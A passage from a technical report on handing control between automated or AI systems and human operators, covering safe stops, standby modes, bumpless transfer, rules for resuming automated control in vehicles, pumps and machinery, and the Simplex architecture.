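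Waymo did not publish its staffing, but an invented example shows how quickly a queue can build. Suppose 10 employees each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, cars send 5 requests a minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises that to 40 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 10 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait another 10 minutes at its junction. Doubling the staff at that point would stop the queue from growing but not shorten it.

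Waymo described the confirmation step as a precaution from its early deployment, which it was now adapting to its current scale. It announced an update that would give the cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out more decisively, and said it planned to improve its emergency procedures. The update reduces the number of confirmation requests, which is probably more useful than answering them faster. It also returns more of the decision to the software, so Waymo needs good evidence that the cars cross these junctions safely without help.

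The harm came from many cars stopping at once when emergency vehicles needed the roads, though each stopped car may have posed little danger by itself. Testing a single car on a track will not reveal this problem. In a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK has suggested that new UN requirements might cover how a system performs when it does not get the expected remote support.

### Where stopping helps, harms or is impossible

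Factory machinery has the oldest and clearest rules for stopping. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the moving parts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate removal of power, with no controlled braking | Off |
| 1 | Controlled stop under power | Off once the machine has stopped |
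| 2 | Controlled stop under power | On |

Cutting the power immediately, as in a category 0 stop, is often not the safest choice. A heavy saw blade that coasts for 40 seconds without power might stop in 4 if the motor brakes it before the power is cut, as in a category 1 stop. Category 0 is still needed if the drive has failed and cannot be relied on to brake. A robot arm that holds a load by motor force may drop it when the power goes, unless it has a mechanical brake. A category 2 stop avoids the drop by keeping the power on, but the machine can then move again, and the standard does not allow it for an emergency stop.

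A drone has to land before it can stop safely. When its radio link fails, the pilot cannot take over, so the drone must already have instructions. It can hover in the hope that the link returns, land where it is, or fly back to its starting point. A headwind can make flying back impossible. Suppose the drone is 3 km away with 8 minutes of battery left and flies at 15 m/s. In still air it needs 3 minutes and 20 seconds to get back. Against a wind of 10 m/s it needs 10 minutes, so it comes down 600 m short. The software therefore has to check whether the battery will last the trip in the current wind before it chooses, and it needs a closer landing site in case the battery won't.

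A programmed return can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its control link after taking off in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its return route, and it strayed into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

An aeroplane in flight cannot pull over and stop, so if its pilot is incapacitated, its fallback has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. Garmin's Autoland, which is conventional automation and not AI, does this for some small aircraft. It chooses an airport by weather, fuel and runway length, makes radio announcements, lands and stops the engines. On the same day as the San Francisco power cut, it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. Garmin described this as the system's first complete use in a real emergency. According to the aircraft's operator, Autoland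 engaged automatically, and the two pilots were conscious and chose to leave it on. The flight is good evidence that the landing works, but the pilots could have intervened throughout.

The effect of stopping an infusion pump depends on the drug. Noradrenaline, which raises dangerously low blood pressure, has a half-life in the blood of about two and a half minutes. Ten minutes after the pump stops, only about 6% of the drug remains, and the patient's blood pressure may have collapsed. The safer fallback is to continue at a preset rate and call for staff. With an opioid painkiller, stopping is usually right, because an overdose can halt breathing, while stopping the drug mainly leaves the patient in pain.

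Stopping insulin protects a patient whose blood sugar is falling, but a person with type 1 diabetes who gets none for many hours can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. A fallback that is safe for an hour may be dangerous if it lasts all night, so it needs its own time limit and a second, louder alarm before that limit expires.

### Article 14 and the stop button

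Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own laws, which only have to take this requirement into account. The wording is still worth testing against cars and aircraft, because designers in every field face the same demand.

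Grammatically, it is the AI system that halts, so switching off the software would be enough. If "safe state" also means that the process must be in a safe condition, the requirement is much harder to meet, and what counts as safe differs from one process to the next.

| Process | If the controller's output simply ceases | What a safe halt would need |
|---|---|---|
| Saw | The blade coasts | Powered braking, then removal of power |
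| Car on a motorway bend | The car leaves its lane | Steering and braking to a suitable stopping place |
| Small multirotor drone | The drone falls | Enough control and battery to land |
| Aeroplane in cruise | The flight path soon drifts | A pilot, or an automatic landing |
| Patient on noradrenaline | Blood pressure falls within minutes | A preset rate until staff arrive |

Pressing a button comes close to meeting the demand only in the case of the saw. In the other cases, something must keep controlling the process after the AI stops, for seconds in the car and perhaps for half an hour in the aeroplane. If the AI has failed, a separate, simpler controller must do this. A supplier could satisfy the stricter reading by stating what replaces the AI's output, which safe condition the process should reach and how long that will take.

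Article 14 also depends on someone being there to press the button. It does little when the driver is asleep or the nurse responsible for a pump is busy with another emergency. Article 15, on robustness, is more relevant to these cases because it mentions backup and fail-safe plans, but only as one way to make a system robust. It does not require a supplier to have such a plan.

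## What the AI does after the human has taken control

Once the nurse has taken control of the pump, the software no longer sets the insulin rate, but it may still be running. The University of York guidance gives two options for this stage, off and hot standby. Designers need finer distinctions, because a system can record without calculating, and a system in standby can also give advice or keep one protective task, such as emergency braking.

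| Setting | What the human gains | What it costs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Certainty that the AI is not acting on the process | A cold start, no record of the manual period, and the loss of any protection the AI gave | A suspected fault in a sensor or in the AI's model |
| Passive recording | A log of readings and manual actions | Little, though a bad sensor fills the log with bad data | A fault that someone will investigate, or a long manual period |
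| Hot standby with isolated outputs | An AI that can resume at once | Work to keep the outputs isolated and the internal values current | A temporary limit, with healthy sensing |
| Standby with advice or protection | A suggestion, or a last defence against an accident | Possible interference, bad advice, and reliance on the system | A narrow task with a sensor that is not in doubt |

### Choosing between off and standby

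The reason for the handover should decide the setting. If a car hands over because it is about to enter two kilometres of roadworks outside its operational design domain, its cameras and software are still working properly, so switching them off gains nothing and means restarting them later. If the car hands over because a camera has slipped out of alignment, everything the software calculates from that camera is doubtful, and off is the better setting.

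Switching off can also clear a fault. On 7 October 2008, one of the three units that supply air and motion data on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, began sending false values. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, found that the unit kept malfunctioning until someone shut it down and worked normally after a restart. But the same unit had failed in the same way two years earlier, so a restart that clears the symptoms should not count as a repair.

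The faulty unit also sent its false airspeeds and angles to other systems as valid data, and none of its built-in tests could detect the problem. A system therefore cannot always determine which setting it should be in. If the cause of a handover is unclear, it is safer to assume a fault and leave the AI off, or only recording, until someone finds the cause.

Repeatedly switching an AI component off and on may harm performance in systems that work in near real time, according to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Its design pattern *AI Mode Switcher* describes a control that lets users turn the AI on and off, much like a kill switch. If an insulin controller needs five minutes of readings after each start, and control returns to it four times an hour, it is unavailable for 20 minutes of every hour. Hot standby avoids this downtime, although a pump that switches control so often probably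 has badly chosen limits.

Passive recording is a useful compromise. A pump that logs what it delivers under manual control can supply most of the dose record the software needs before it resumes. The pump cannot log an injection from a separate syringe, so the nurse still has to check the total dose.

### Keeping a protective function

UN Regulation No. 157 prohibits a car from switching to another function that continuously steers or controls speed when a driver takes over from an automated lane keeping system. Emergency braking and stability control must stay on. This division is sensible because a driver who has just taken the wheel should not have to wonder what else is steering, while emergency braking acts rarely and briefly. The regulation also allows some corrective steering that fades out as the driver gets used to the task.

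A protective function that stays on after a human takes control can act on false sensor data, as happened on Qantas Flight 72. The autopilot disconnected two seconds after the false data began, and the captain took manual control, according to Code7700's *case study qantas 72*. But the A330's flight control computers, which are conventional automation and not AI, stay active in manual flight. They use the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, partly to prevent a stall. Two minutes after the captain took over, at 37,000 feet, they pitched the nose down in response to false readings.

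The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The ATSB counted at least 110 injured among the 303 passengers and nine among the 12 crew. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

To guard against false readings, the computers compared three measurements of the angle of attack. If one of the two they normally averaged disagreed with the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. Like the holds in the transfer state, this one had a fixed time limit, and it failed when false readings arrived 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus later redesigned the method.

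Protective functions should not always switch off when a human takes over. The ATSB knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. The crew of Air France 447, another A330, had the opposite problem, having lost some protections that might have helped.

A designer has to check whether each protective function relies on the suspect sensor. A car with a misaligned camera should turn off any automatic braking that depends on that camera, but it could keep automatic braking that relies only on radar. This check matters most where one bad reading can move the controls, as it could on the Boeing 737 MAX.

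Advice needs the same check, even though a human decides whether to act on it. The BEA thought that the flight director's repeated return on Air France 447 made its guidance more credible, because the display seemed to have become valid again. It recommended that Europe's regulator review when crews should have to restore the display themselves.

### Isolating the outputs

Isolation means that the AI's commands cannot reach the pump motor, valve or brake while the human has control. A "standby" flag inside the AI's program is weak isolation, because a fault in that program could make it ignore the flag. A switch next to the actuator is better because it connects either the human's command or the AI's, and while the human has control it blocks the AI's command whatever state the software is in.

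The AI's commands can bypass the switch that gives a human control. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) explains that in large plants, an advanced controller often sends targets to simpler controllers, which move the valves. If an operator takes over a valve but the AI keeps changing the target, the changes have no effect until the operator returns the simple controller to automatic. That controller then follows a target that no person chose. A network can also store the AI's commands and deliver them after the human takes over. An AI that still adjusts alarm limits can silence a warning that a nurse now depends on.

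The usual sign that the AI is poorly isolated is that the process changes without human input. For example, a nurse might set a pump to 2 units an hour and find it at 2.4 ten minutes later. A less obvious sign is that an operator keeps making the same correction. Tracing the cause of either requires a log at the actuator that records who or what sent each command.

A tester can manually hold the pump at 2 units an hour while forcing the AI to command zero, then its maximum rate, then an invalid value. The motor should not respond to any of these commands, and no stored command should reach it when control is transferred. The tester should repeat this after a power cut, because a switch may start up in the wrong position.

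Some designs deliberately leave the AI connected. *Shared Linear Quadratic Regulation Control* (Abu-Khalaf, Karaman and Rus, 2019) proposes a learning controller that runs in parallel with a human operator, improves on the human's action with minimal intervention, and can take over completely if necessary. The operator needs to know whether the AI is sharing control in this way or is on standby. Many learning controllers also add small random changes to their commands to learn how the process responds. A controller on standby should not do this, and the shared controller in the 2019 paper avoids doing it continuously, partly to interfere less with the human.

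### Bumpless transfer

An AI with perfectly isolated outputs can still jolt the process when it resumes control. Engineers have solved this problem for PID controllers, a type of conventional automation that combines the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 11,000 industrial controllers in which 97% of those that regulate a process were PID.

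Consider a controller that opens a steam valve using the first two of these terms:

u = Kp·e + I

Here *u* is the valve opening in per cent, *e* is how many degrees the temperature is below its target, *Kp* is a fixed gain and *I* is the accumulated error. With *Kp* = 2, *e* = 5 and *I* = 30, the valve is 40% open.

An operator who suspects a leak switches to manual and holds the valve at 40% for 120 seconds. The temperature stays 5 degrees low. The controller keeps calculating and adds 0.1·*e*, or 0.5, to *I* every second.

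| Seconds in manual | Actual valve opening | *I* without tracking | Output without tracking | *I* with tracking | Output with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30 | 40% | 30 | 40% |
| 60 | 40% | 60 | 70% | 30 | 40% |
| 120 | 40% | 90 | 100% | 30 | 40% |

Without tracking, the valve jumps from 40% to fully open as soon as the operator switches back to automatic, although nothing in the process requires it. The accumulated error is useful only while the controller's output affects the temperature, and for two minutes that output had no effect.

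Tracking removes the jump by setting *I* to the manual output minus *Kp·e*, so the controller's calculated output always equals the operator's manual output. In the example, *I* is 40 − 10 = 30. If the operator had moved the valve to 55%, tracking would have set *I* to 45, and the controller would have resumed from 55%.

Controllers often do this gradually, by a method known as back-calculation. For the valve controller, the form that Åström and Murray give becomes:

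dI/dt = ki·e + kaw·(u − ua)

The first term accumulates error as usual, with *ki* = 0.1 per second. In the second, *u* is the output that reaches the process, *ua* is the output the controller calculates, and *kaw* sets how strongly the difference between them corrects *I*. Under automatic control the two outputs are normally equal, so the second term is zero. Under manual control, the second term moves the calculated output towards the operator's.

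The match is not quite exact while an error remains. *I* stops changing when the two terms cancel, which leaves a difference of *ki·e*/*kaw*. With *kaw* = 1 per second, the controller settles at 40.5% instead of 40%, a bump that hardly matters. With *kaw* = 0.1, it settles at 45%. If the gain is very high, measurement noise can reset *I* when it should not.

The same correction prevents a related fault called windup, which can occur without any human involvement. In both cases, the controller's calculated output differs from what the process receives. Åström and Murray simulate a car on cruise control that reaches a hill so steep that the throttle hits its limit. The accumulated error keeps growing even though the throttle cannot open further. The car is back at its set speed 20 seconds after reaching the hill, but it then overshoots and takes another 15 seconds to settle.

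Industrial products include this as a standard function. The PID controller from MathWorks, an engineering software company, has a tracking mode for manual operation and a control mode for automatic operation. *Development of Anti-windup PI Control and Bumpless Control Transfer Methodology* applies back-calculation and a tracking mode to the controller for a nuclear plant's water supply. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a version that adjusts a fixed offset, for controllers that do not accumulate error. One configuration setting disables that version, so an assessor should check the installed controller's settings as well as the manual.

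A bumpless transfer prevents a jump at the switch, but it does not make the following minutes safe. In the example, the temperature is still 5 degrees low when the controller resumes, so the controller opens the valve by another 0.5 percentage points every second. If the temperature took a minute to respond, the valve would go from 40% to 70%, even if the operator had been holding it at 40% because of a leak.

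Some plants avoid this by also changing the target. In a question published by ISA Interchange, Brian Hrankowsky reports that 99% of people use "bumpless transfer" to mean that the target matches the measured value when the controller returns to automatic. The controller then does nothing until one of the two changes. This works well for a tank that an operator has deliberately brought to a new level. It would be dangerous for a patient whose blood sugar has risen to 15 mmol/L under manual control, because 15 would become the pump's target.

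Under the definition Hrankowsky reports, the output should also stay the same when control switches to manual. Sriwijaya Air 182 lacked this protection, and the autopilot's large roll correction vanished when the autopilot disconnected. If the AI is holding an unusual output, the human should start from that output and be able to see how unusual it is.

### Learned controllers in standby

A neural network that controls a pump has no single number like *I* to reset. Its memory, if it has any, may consist of hundreds of values with no individual meaning, so an engineer cannot simply solve for the values that reproduce the nurse's last rate. As with tracking, the controller's memory still has to reflect what happened to the process, not what the controller would have done.

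The closest established method is for controllers with an observer, a component that uses sensor readings and commands to estimate what the sensors cannot measure. Åström and Murray point out that when an actuator reaches its limit, an uncorrected observer receives the command rather than the input actually applied. They correct this by feeding it the applied input, and they do the same for manual control. For a learned controller in standby, this means feeding in the actions the human took.

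Software in standby can misjudge a patient's response to a drug if it counts its own commands as doses given. Suppose insulin software in standby calculates a rate of 5 units an hour while the nurse gives 2. After two hours, the software has recorded 10 units, but the patient has received 4. Blood sugar is higher than 10 units would explain, so the software estimates that each unit has only 40% of its true effect. When it resumes control, it could give 2.5 times the correct dose. To prevent this, the software should calculate the dose from the pump motor's measured movement and add any insulin the nurse gave by other means.

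Stale estimates like this produce a growing gap between predicted and measured blood sugar. A system in standby can check for this continuously by predicting blood sugar 20 minutes ahead and comparing the prediction with the later reading. If its errors grow once the nurse takes over, it is probably not accounting for some of the nurse's actions. A frozen estimate is easier to detect because it stays the same while the patient's readings change.

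Even with the right history, the AI's output may differ from the human's at the moment of transfer. A designer can have the AI start from the human's output and move gradually to its own. If the nurse is giving 2 units an hour and the software calculates 5, a 30-minute transition would start at 2, pass 3.5 after 15 minutes and reach 5 at the end, provided the calculated rate does not change.

Fading can hide a disagreement between the human and the software, a drawback that tracking a PID controller mostly lacks. In the valve example, the jump to 100% came from an accounting error, so tracking removes it without any loss. But a difference of 3 units an hour between a nurse and a learned controller may be a real disagreement about what the patient needs, so the screen should display both rates before the nurse decides whether to let the software resume.

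A human can also leave the process in a condition that was rare in the AI's training. Software that has mostly kept blood sugar between 6 and 10 mmol/L will have little data on a patient at 16 mmol/L who has just had a large insulin injection, so its output may be unreliable even if its sensors and memory are correct.

Research on robots suggests one way to reduce this problem. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) trains a robot for industrial assembly while an operator stands by with a hand controller. While the operator holds down a button, their movements replace the robot's. The operator can also deliberately cause rare failures so that the robot has to learn to recover from them. A pump manufacturer could similarly train its software on simulated patients, starting from conditions in which real nurses have handed control back.

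### Learning from the human's emergency actions

In SHaRe-RL, the operator's interventions also become training data. This makes sense in a workshop, where the operator steps in to demonstrate a better movement and a separate layer of the system limits the robot's contact forces. In normal service, people often take over for reasons the AI has no data on. A nurse might stop the insulin at a blood sugar of 9 because the line is leaking. Software trained on this action could learn to stop insulin at 9 in patients whose lines are fine.

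The risk depends on how the AI learns. Software that imitates people will copy the action regardless of the reason for it. SHaRe-RL uses off-policy reinforcement learning, which can learn from actions that someone else chose but scores them by a measure of success. This offers some protection only if the measure accounts for what the human was trying to prevent. A driver who swerves across a lane marking to avoid a child may score badly on lane keeping, and the score may not include the fact that the child was unhurt.

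Learning during standby also means the AI may have changed by the time it resumes. SHaRe-RL sends updated settings for its neural network to the robot at fixed intervals during training. If a pump on a ward were updated this way, the nurse could hand control back to untested software that behaves differently from the version that gave it up.

This failure appears as changed behaviour in ordinary conditions after a period of human control. The manufacturer can look for it by running the software on the same recorded cases before and after that period, but preventing it is simpler. The software can record the human's actions while its settings stay frozen. The manufacturer can later decide which actions to learn from, with the reasons attached, and test the new version before releasing it.

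### Operators who lean on the standby system

An AI that gives advice in standby may end up in control again without anyone deciding that it should. If the screen shows a recommended rate and the nurse enters it every time, the software is in effect setting the rate. This matters most when the AI handed over control because its calculation was doubtful.

Instructors cannot reliably tell from records alone whether nurses are relying on the display. A nurse who enters the recommended rate 98 times out of 100 may be copying it or may have reached the same answer independently. Instructors can distinguish the two in a simulation by including some recommendations that are clearly wrong. If there are 20 of these and nurses follow 12, they are relying on the display. Another sign is a sharp drop in performance when the instructor removes the advice.

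Drivers who expect emergency braking to stop the car could follow more closely or look away from the road for longer. That would be a mistake, because emergency braking acts late and may miss some hazards. To check for this, a manufacturer could compare following distances and glances away from the road with the function on and off, although drivers in a test may behave more carefully than usual.

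When the pump still gives advice, it may help to have the nurse enter a rate before the pump displays its recommendation, with a query if the two differ widely. The nurse then has to make a judgement each time, and the software can still catch a slip such as entering 20 units instead of 2. This takes a few seconds longer, so it suits routine rate changes better than emergencies.

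## Conditions for giving control back to the AI

Control sometimes has to pass to a human immediately because the AI can no longer handle the situation. Returning control to the AI can nearly always wait, because a person already has it and can keep it. The main exception is when that person cannot keep control, such as when a driver is falling asleep. Otherwise, a single failed check should be enough to block the return.

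### Six checks before the AI resumes

| Check | What the system can establish itself | What it needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The cause of the handover is known and gone | Whether the symptom has stopped | Why it began, above all if the sensing or the model was wrong |
| Conditions are within the operational design domain | Anything it measures, such as rain, road type or blood sugar | Anything it has no sensor for, such as a new drug |
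| Sensing and estimates are valid | Self-tests, agreement between sensors, errors in its own predictions | An independent reading, such as a blood test |
| Outputs match | The gap between its output and the human's | Whether a large gap is a real disagreement |
| A person has deliberately asked | That someone operated the control | That they meant to, and know what they will get |
| The new mode is confirmed | That its commands reach the actuator | That the person has noticed the change |

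The cause of the handover should be checked first, because a symptom can stop while its cause remains. For example, if a loose cable interrupted a patient's glucose readings, the readings may return whenever the patient lies still. The software will then pass every other check until the patient turns over. The software can confirm that the readings are back, but a nurse has to check the cable.

Conditions must also stay within the design domain long enough to justify another handover. On the figures used earlier for Regulation No. 157, a car travelling at 30 m/s has to begin its next transition demand at least 413 m before it leaves the motorway. If the exit is 1 km away, the system would drive for less than 20 seconds before that demand, so the driver might as well keep control.

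Self-tests detect broken sensors more reliably than they detect plausible but wrong readings, so the sensing check needs a second source where one exists. The earlier discussion of bumpless transfer covers output matching.

A request to resume should expire. Suppose a nurse presses "resume" for a pump at 16:00 and a check fails. If the check succeeds at 16:20, when the nurse is at another bed, the software should not take control. The nurse agreed to supervise the pump 20 minutes earlier and may know nothing about its current condition.

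Confirmation matters most when the system refuses to take control. A driver who presses the button and assumes the car is steering may let go of the wheel, leaving nobody in control. UN Regulation No. 157 requires only a visual signal for a refusal, but it requires both a visual signal and a sound when the driver switches the system off without the car first asking them to take over. A sound would be at least as useful for a refusal, because a driver who expects the car to take over has a reason to look away.

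### Rules for leaving a minimal-risk condition

The rules differ most on whether a machine may decide for itself that it can resume. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles. Such a vehicle may leave its minimal-risk condition only after confirmation that the cause of the stop is gone. The confirmation can come from the system's self-checks "or/and" from an operator, on board or remote, so a vehicle may set off again without human involvement.

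Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, report a stricter rule in ISO 23793-1, which always requires human interaction with the system to resume operation. However, the EU rule is more specific about what someone must establish first. Under the ISO rule, pressing a button counts as human interaction even if the person doesn't know why the car stopped. A careful manufacturer would combine the two rules by having a person confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

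German and Swiss law give the remote operator a more definite task. According to Kröger and Brettin, the car proposes one or more manoeuvres for rejoining traffic, and the operator checks them and accepts or selects one. In Germany, the operator must also suggest an alternative if the stationary car requests one, and the car carries it out only if its own system accepts it. This lets either the operator or the car block a manoeuvre, which is useful because the operator may notice a police officer's signal that the software has misread, while the car's sensors may detect a cyclist outside the operator's camera view. In Switzerland, if the system cannot move the car, only a driver at the scene may move it.

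The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. If a car only appears to have left its design domain, for example because of a brief positioning error, it may continue as soon as it confirms that it is still inside. A driver may also take a car out of a minimal-risk condition by switching to manual and driving it away. This second rule is sensible because nobody should have to fix a software fault before moving a car that blocks a ramp.

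For automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157 requires a new engine start before anyone can reactivate a system that has completed a minimum risk manoeuvre. The driver must then act deliberately, and seven conditions must hold:

- the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened
- the driver is available to take over
- no failure affects the system's safe operation
- the data recorder works
- weather and infrastructure allow operation
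- the self-check succeeds
- the road is of a permitted type.

None of these conditions requires anyone to know why the car stopped. A restart ensures a pause and a deliberate act, but it can also clear the symptom of a fault that will return, as happened with the data unit on Qantas flight 72.

Factory machinery has the most demanding procedure. Under ISO 13849-1, the international standard for safety-related machine controls, a person resets the machine by hand after a safeguard has stopped it, and the reset works only if all the safeguards are operating. After the reset, the machine still needs a separate command to start. The reset control must be outside the danger zone, with a good view into it, so that the person can see whether anyone is still inside.

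| Rule | Who or what clears the return | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| EU, fully automated vehicles | Self-checks, an operator or both | The cause has gone |
| ISO 23793-1 | Always a human | A human has interacted with the system |
| German law | The operator, with the car able to refuse | Both accept the manoeuvre |
| Swiss law | The operator, or a driver at the scene if the car cannot move itself | The operator has accepted a manoeuvre |
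| EU, valet parking | As for other EU vehicles, or a driver who takes the car away | The cause has gone, or the car is in manual mode |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | The driver | A new engine start and seven conditions |
| ISO 13849-1, machinery | A person with a view of the danger zone | All safeguards work, and a separate start command follows |

Whether a system can clear itself to resume or needs a human's approval should probably depend on why it stopped. A car that has stopped for a hailstorm can measure when the hail has ended, and making it wait for a busy operator leaves it exposed for longer. Such waits can be long, as the backlog of Waymo's cars in San Francisco showed. After a collision, a sensing fault or an unexplained stop, the car's own assessment is in doubt, so a human should have to clear the car to resume.

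Under the EU's rule for accidents, a car that has been in an accident must aim to stop and then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It may not resume normal operation until self-checks or an operator confirm that it is safe to operate, but the rule leaves a gap because it does not require this confirmation before the manoeuvre. In the Cruise collision, the harm after the first stop came from a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk, so a check made only afterwards would not have prevented it. The valet parking rules come closer to addressing this problem with a test in which the tester places the smallest object the car can detect around the stationary car, and the car must not set off.

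### What a remote operator has to decide

Kröger and Brettin argue that the rules mostly cover what happens until the car stops, and that what follows can be just as hard. For privately owned cars, they list 27 causes of a minimal risk manoeuvre in three groups. Seventeen arise within the design domain, such as a power failure, a lost radio link, flash ice or a passenger who interferes. Four involve the domain's limits, including a driver who did not take over when the car left the domain. The designers did not expect or consider the other six.

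The last group is the hardest to cover with self-checks. A car can test whether rain has eased because an engineer anticipated rain and built a test for it. The car probably has no test for whether a combination of events the engineers could not imagine has ended, and clean results from its other tests are little evidence that it has.

The operator has to choose between leaving the car where it is, moving it a short way with whatever still works ("limping"), and returning it to traffic. The best choice depends on both where the car stopped and why.

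| Where the car has stopped | Danger of staying | Danger of moving | What Kröger and Brettin favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | Fast traffic from behind | A lost connection partway, a swerve into a faster lane, or drivers who expect the car to stay still | Moving soon, to the shoulder or back into traffic |
| Motorway hard shoulder | Usually the lowest available, though not always acceptable | Joining fast traffic | Often staying |
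| Lane on a slower road | Lower, because speeds differ less | A fault that makes any movement risky | Moving aside if the car can do it safely |
| Edge of a slower road | Small | Unnecessary if help is coming | Staying while someone arranges recovery |

Even for a car with no faults, staying stopped can be better than joining a motorway from a standstill. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² in the traffic lane, it needs 15 seconds and 225 m to reach 30 m/s. A vehicle behind it at 30 m/s covers 450 m in that time. The gap behind must therefore be at least 225 m, or 285 m for the other driver to keep a two-second distance without braking. The gap can be shorter if the hard shoulder is clear enough for the car to gain speed there first.

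The decision to return control also depends on how long the car would otherwise have to wait. In another invented example, a car waiting on the shoulder has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a serious collision each minute, while rejoining traffic carries a 1 in 500 chance in total. Waiting reaches the same total risk after 40 minutes, so if a recovery truck can arrive sooner, the car should stay on the shoulder, even if its software has passed every check.

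Under the EU's 2022 rules, an operator may ask a stopped car to limp to a nearby preferable place at no more than 6 km/h. At that speed, 100 m takes one minute and 2 km takes 20 minutes, so the car can reach a shoulder but rarely the next motorway exit, which Kröger and Brettin also consider as a destination. The rules don't allow the operator to drive the car remotely, so the automated system has to do the driving with whatever abilities it has left.

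The operator also sees the scene mostly through the car's own cameras and other sensors. If one of these caused the stop, the operator is judging the car using data from the part that may be faulty. Kröger and Brettin recommend using other sources, such as technical services, when the car cannot supply reliable data. A passenger who can see outside may sometimes be the best source available.

To examine these choices, Kröger and Brettin drew scenario trees for five of the 27 causes. Each tree starts from a cause, such as a failed power supply, and branches at yes-or-no questions until each path reaches an outcome. The questions might include whether a backup supply works, whether the car can reach the shoulder and whether the operator can connect. Ten questions produce up to 1,024 paths, so Kröger and Brettin had to make many assumptions to keep the trees manageable.

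In most cases the car could stop safely. In some, it would have kept driving where doing so broke traffic rules or in conditions it wasn't designed for, which raises the question of whether someone outside the car should monitor it continuously. Many paths ended with the car temporarily back on the road with a partly defective system, and the operator was responsible for allowing it.

The evidence behind the trees is thin. They came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight knowledgeable participants, and the article is a preprint. The branches carry no probabilities, so the trees can show that an outcome is possible but not how often it happens. No operators worked through the cases under time pressure. The trees are best used as a list of questions that a manufacturer should answer with its own data. Kröger and Brettin claim neither completeness nor general validity for them.

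Their most far-reaching suggestion is to restrict the design domain to places where the car could stop at an acceptable risk. A car that can drive through a long tunnel would then avoid it if a breakdown there would strand the car in a live lane. This could exclude many useful roads, including motorways without a hard shoulder. But operators would not have to choose between two unacceptable options, a problem that training cannot solve.

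### Preventing rapid switching

A system that leaves and re-enters automatic mode at the same threshold can switch back and forth when conditions hover near that threshold, and each switch requires the human to go through another handover. The usual solution is hysteresis (a stricter threshold for return than for exit) combined with a minimum dwell time before the return.

In this invented example, a car may drive itself only if visibility is at least 150 m. One design hands control to the driver when visibility falls below 150 m and takes it back when visibility returns to 150 m. The other also hands over below 150 m, but takes control back only after visibility has stayed at 180 m or more for three minutes. For simplicity, every handover is immediate.

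| Minute | Visibility (m) | In control with one threshold | In control with the stricter return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | AI | AI |
| 1 | 148 | Human | Human |
| 2 | 153 | AI | Human |
| 3 | 147 | Human | Human |
| 4 | 165 | AI | Human |
| 5 | 182 | AI | Human |
| 6 | 185 | AI | Human |
| 7 | 188 | AI | Human |
| 8 | 190 | AI | AI |

The single threshold causes four changes of control in four minutes. The stricter return causes two, but adds five minutes of manual driving. The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the normal fluctuation of the measurement, which is about 6 m in minutes 1 to 3. The dwell time should apply only to the return, because a car that drops below its exit threshold must not wait three minutes before handing control to the driver.

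Under Regulation No. 157, the conditions for entering and leaving automated mode are the same. If any of the seven activation conditions ceases to hold, the system must generally issue a transition demand at once. The car can't switch back by itself because the driver has to reactivate the system each time, but a driver who does so in patchy fog may get a new demand within seconds.

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 assistance, which the driver has to supervise. An assistance feature that has been switched on can move between "active" and "stand-by" as conditions change, and the manufacturer must have a strategy to avoid rapid fluctuation between them. The regulation sets no thresholds or times, so an assessor has to judge whether the strategy is adequate.

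It also divides stand-by into a passive mode, in which nothing prevents the feature from becoming active, and an inactive mode, in which a condition blocks it. This distinction could be useful to other designers, because a nurse who sees only "standby" on a pump cannot tell whether pressing "resume" will work.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have worked on a related problem, the switch between a complex controller and a simple one. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a high-performance controller normally runs the process. A decision module monitors the process and switches to a simpler, well-understood controller before the process reaches a state from which the simpler one could not recover.

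*Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Dung Phan and colleagues, applies the Simplex design to neural networks, with a ground rover and an artificial pancreas among its test cases. They describe the traditional design as leaving the simple controller in charge permanently after a switch, and they add a way to return control to the neural controller. In one version, the system simulates the neural controller from the present state and returns control only if the simulation does not trigger another switch within a set time.

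This creates two thresholds. For example, a rover heading for a wall at 4 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 4 m to stop. If its decision module acts every half-second, the rover covers 2 m between decisions, so the module has to switch to the simple controller when the wall is less than 6 m away, which is the exit threshold. For the neural controller to resume at 4 m/s and run for three seconds without triggering another switch, the rover needs a further 12 m, so the return threshold is 18 m. The gap between the thresholds depends on how long the designer wants the next period of neural control to last.

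This method is attractive because it bases the return of control on a prediction instead of an arbitrary margin. It is less suitable when the other controller is a person, because the simple controller in Simplex is always ready within a fraction of a second, while a driver needs several seconds and may be less ready on the third request than on the first. For a handover to a person, the simulated period should therefore last minutes. The prediction also depends on the accuracy of its model, and an undetected sensor fault would corrupt the simulation.

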